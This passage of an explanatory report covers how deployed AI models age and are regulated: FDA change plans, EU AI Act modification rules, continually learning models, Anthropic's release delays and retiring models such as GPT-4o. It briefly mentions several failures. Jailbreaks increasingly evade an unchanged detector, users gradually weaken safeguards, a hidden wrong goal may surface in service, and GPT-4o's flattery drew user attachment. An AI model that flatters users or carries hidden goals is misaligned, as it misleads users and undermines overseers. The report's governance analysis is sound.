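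Few makers have used these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. One drawback is that a maker has to foresee the change, so a plan can cover adding a measurement or retraining on newer scans, but not a fault that nobody has discovered.

### The EU's rules on modified systems

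The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must have the system assessed before sale and again after any "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if a change such as a different software architecture might affect its compliance. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance, as long as the original assessment covered them.

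These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, amended the Act and postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

A frozen model can age badly without undergoing a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, so the more relevant duty is in Article 72, which requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, interpret this for medical AI as continuous monitoring of real-world performance, incidents, results for different groups of patients, and drift. How well the Act deals with ageing models will depend on what providers have to measure and what they must do when the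 results get worse.

The limits of a planned change are also unclear. Khan and Saeed point out that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give in advance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The drift bounds described earlier could one day give such plans a measurable limit, but they do not yet work on leading chatbots.

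Khan and Saeed describe a hypothetical case that many deployers could face. A company builds a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care, using another developer's general model. The developer retrains the model, and the chatbot starts ranking patients differently although the company has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed interpret this as a substantial modification because it affects clinical performance, so the company would have to arrange a new assessment and return to the last approved version in the meantime. They recommend a contract that requires the developer to announce such changes. Their interpretation is not settled law, but it gives medical companies a strong reason to insist on a fixed snapshot of the model.

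Strict rules on updates can discourage makers from updating their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell devices with a model that never changes. In the formula, raising C from 4 to 20 likewise lengthened the best interval from six months to ten. The proposed reform would write change control plans into EU device law as well. That should help with routine updates, but a sudden change in medical advice or in a device's patients may still fall outside the plan.

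### When each user has a different model

These rules work best when one company controls a small number of versions. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) examines what would happen if models kept learning from individual users, and finds problems with several common approaches to regulation.

Some laws, including parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain new ones in use. An audit before release could also miss later changes. A model might learn dangerous biology from ordinary work at a drug company, or a user might gradually weaken its safeguards. Rules about how a developer runs its business would also be somewhat less effective, because important changes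 would happen after the developer had released the model.

Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but had little chance of understanding it, while the developer, who understands such risks best, no longer controls the model. Wilf-Townsend does not settle who should pay. He expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which could intrude on users' privacy.

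He acknowledges that this is speculative, since no general-purpose model learned this way when he wrote. A frozen model avoids most of these problems, but its effects can still come to differ from what its audit found. A regulator who chose frozen models to keep responsibility clear would therefore still need somebody to repeat the tests under current conditions.

### Slower releases and longer service lives

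Deployers may have to keep models longer because developers are slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development but argues that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe. Anthropic, which he runs, has begun to do this. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. It also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

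Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader wonders whether the company will use the time for later training stages it would have carried out anyway.

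The pause in releases affects deployers more directly than the training delay, which affects a model that would not have been available for months. The pause keeps current models in service until the filters are good enough, and Anthropic has not set a date for that. Six extra weeks of service is still a useful working figure, because the earlier sections give rough speeds for several kinds of ageing.

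Outdated facts would not be much of a problem if a model stayed in service six weeks longer. A model whose reliable knowledge is eight months old at release is 20 months behind after a year of service. Six more weeks would make that just over 21 months, and retrieval can supply many of the missing facts. Public values would hardly change in that time. At the typical pace estimated earlier, opinion shifts by about 0.0006 in six weeks on a scale from 0 to 1. Even French opinion on the environment moved by only about a third of a percentage point in an average six weeks.

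The mix of users can change faster. If the rise in personal use of Claude described earlier was steady, it was about 3.5 percentage points every six weeks. A deployer can retest its current model as the mix changes, and revising the instructions may be enough to fix any problems it finds.

Attackers benefit most from the extra time if nobody updates the safeguards. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, the share of jailbreaks that an unchanged detector missed rose by an average of about 0.8 percentage points every six weeks. But an operator can retrain a filter without changing the model's weights, and Anthropic says it is waiting for better filters.

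Keeping a model in service longer gives it more chances to encounter conditions that reveal a wrong goal, even though the goal does not grow with time. But it also gives the developer more time to look for such goals in the next model, and users spend less time with a replacement whose faults nobody knows yet.

In the illustrative formula, a six-week delay stretches the interval from 6 months to 7.4 and raises the average monthly cost from 3.00 to 3.07. That increase is small for deployers, so the delay doesn't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. A one-year delay stretches the interval to 18 months and raises the cost to 5, so it would have to prevent much more harm, unless operators kept their documents, instructions and filters current in the meantime.

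Longer gaps between models could become normal. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Both estimates come from a model of AI progress and concern capabilities, not release dates. If releases become rarer, each new version will probably differ more from the one before, and comparing them will probably take deployers longer.

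### Retiring a model

Age alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model. An operator should withdraw it from a task when no patch brings its failures back within the limit, or at once when a failure could cause irreversible damage. The operator should also consider what people would use instead. Suppose a health chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of questions. Withdrawing it helps users if they would otherwise call a nurse who gives harmful answers 1% of the time, but not if they would switch to a chatbot that gives them 6% of the time.

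Developers also retire models for other reasons, such as low use. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people used. The figure may make demand look lower than it was, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people.

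OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that, after many requests from paying customers, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. Some customers needed more time to move their work to another model, and others missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says it used their feedback to give later models more personality and to let users adjust it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who started building their own versions of the model as the second withdrawal approached.

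Users' attachment to a model is weak evidence that it is fit for use. Users liked GPT-4o partly for its flattery, for example. But their distress at losing a model is a harm that the operator should count. A sudden withdrawal may push the most dependent users towards home-made copies with fewer safeguards. A gentler method is to close the model to new users first, announce a retirement date, let existing users try the replacement alongside it, and offer help to those who seem to rely on it for company. If the model is encouraging people to hurt themselves, the operator should switch it off or restrict it immediately.

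A model retired from a chat service may still be available to some users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available through the company's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own products. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations can also keep some older models in ChatGPT for a limited period if their work depends on them. A model that the public can no longer select may therefore still answer other companies' customers, and each of those companies has to check for itself whether the model is still suitable.

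Businesses often have good reasons to want a model whose behaviour never changes. They may have tested a long chain of software around one snapshot, or a regulator may have approved only that snapshot. But the developer decides when to retire it. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice of its final removal from ChatGPT. A hospital supplier that needs three months to test a replacement and another month to get it approved could not have switched in that time. OpenAI gave more notice for GPT-5, announcing its retirement three months ahead.

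Before it builds anything, such a business should seek a contract that names an exact snapshot and promises a notice period longer than the time needed to test and approve a successor. The contract should also guarantee some weeks when both versions are available, so that the business can compare their answers one by one. If no developer will agree to this, the business can run an open-weight model on its own machines. It then controls the retirement date, but it also has to maintain the filters and watch for new attacks itself.

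Developers should keep a copy of a retired model's weights even after they stop letting people use it. Investigators will need the copy if somebody later reports harm from an old answer. Researchers could also use old models for the missing test of values described earlier. Outsiders can run that test on open-weight models at any time, but they need the developer to give them access to closed ones.
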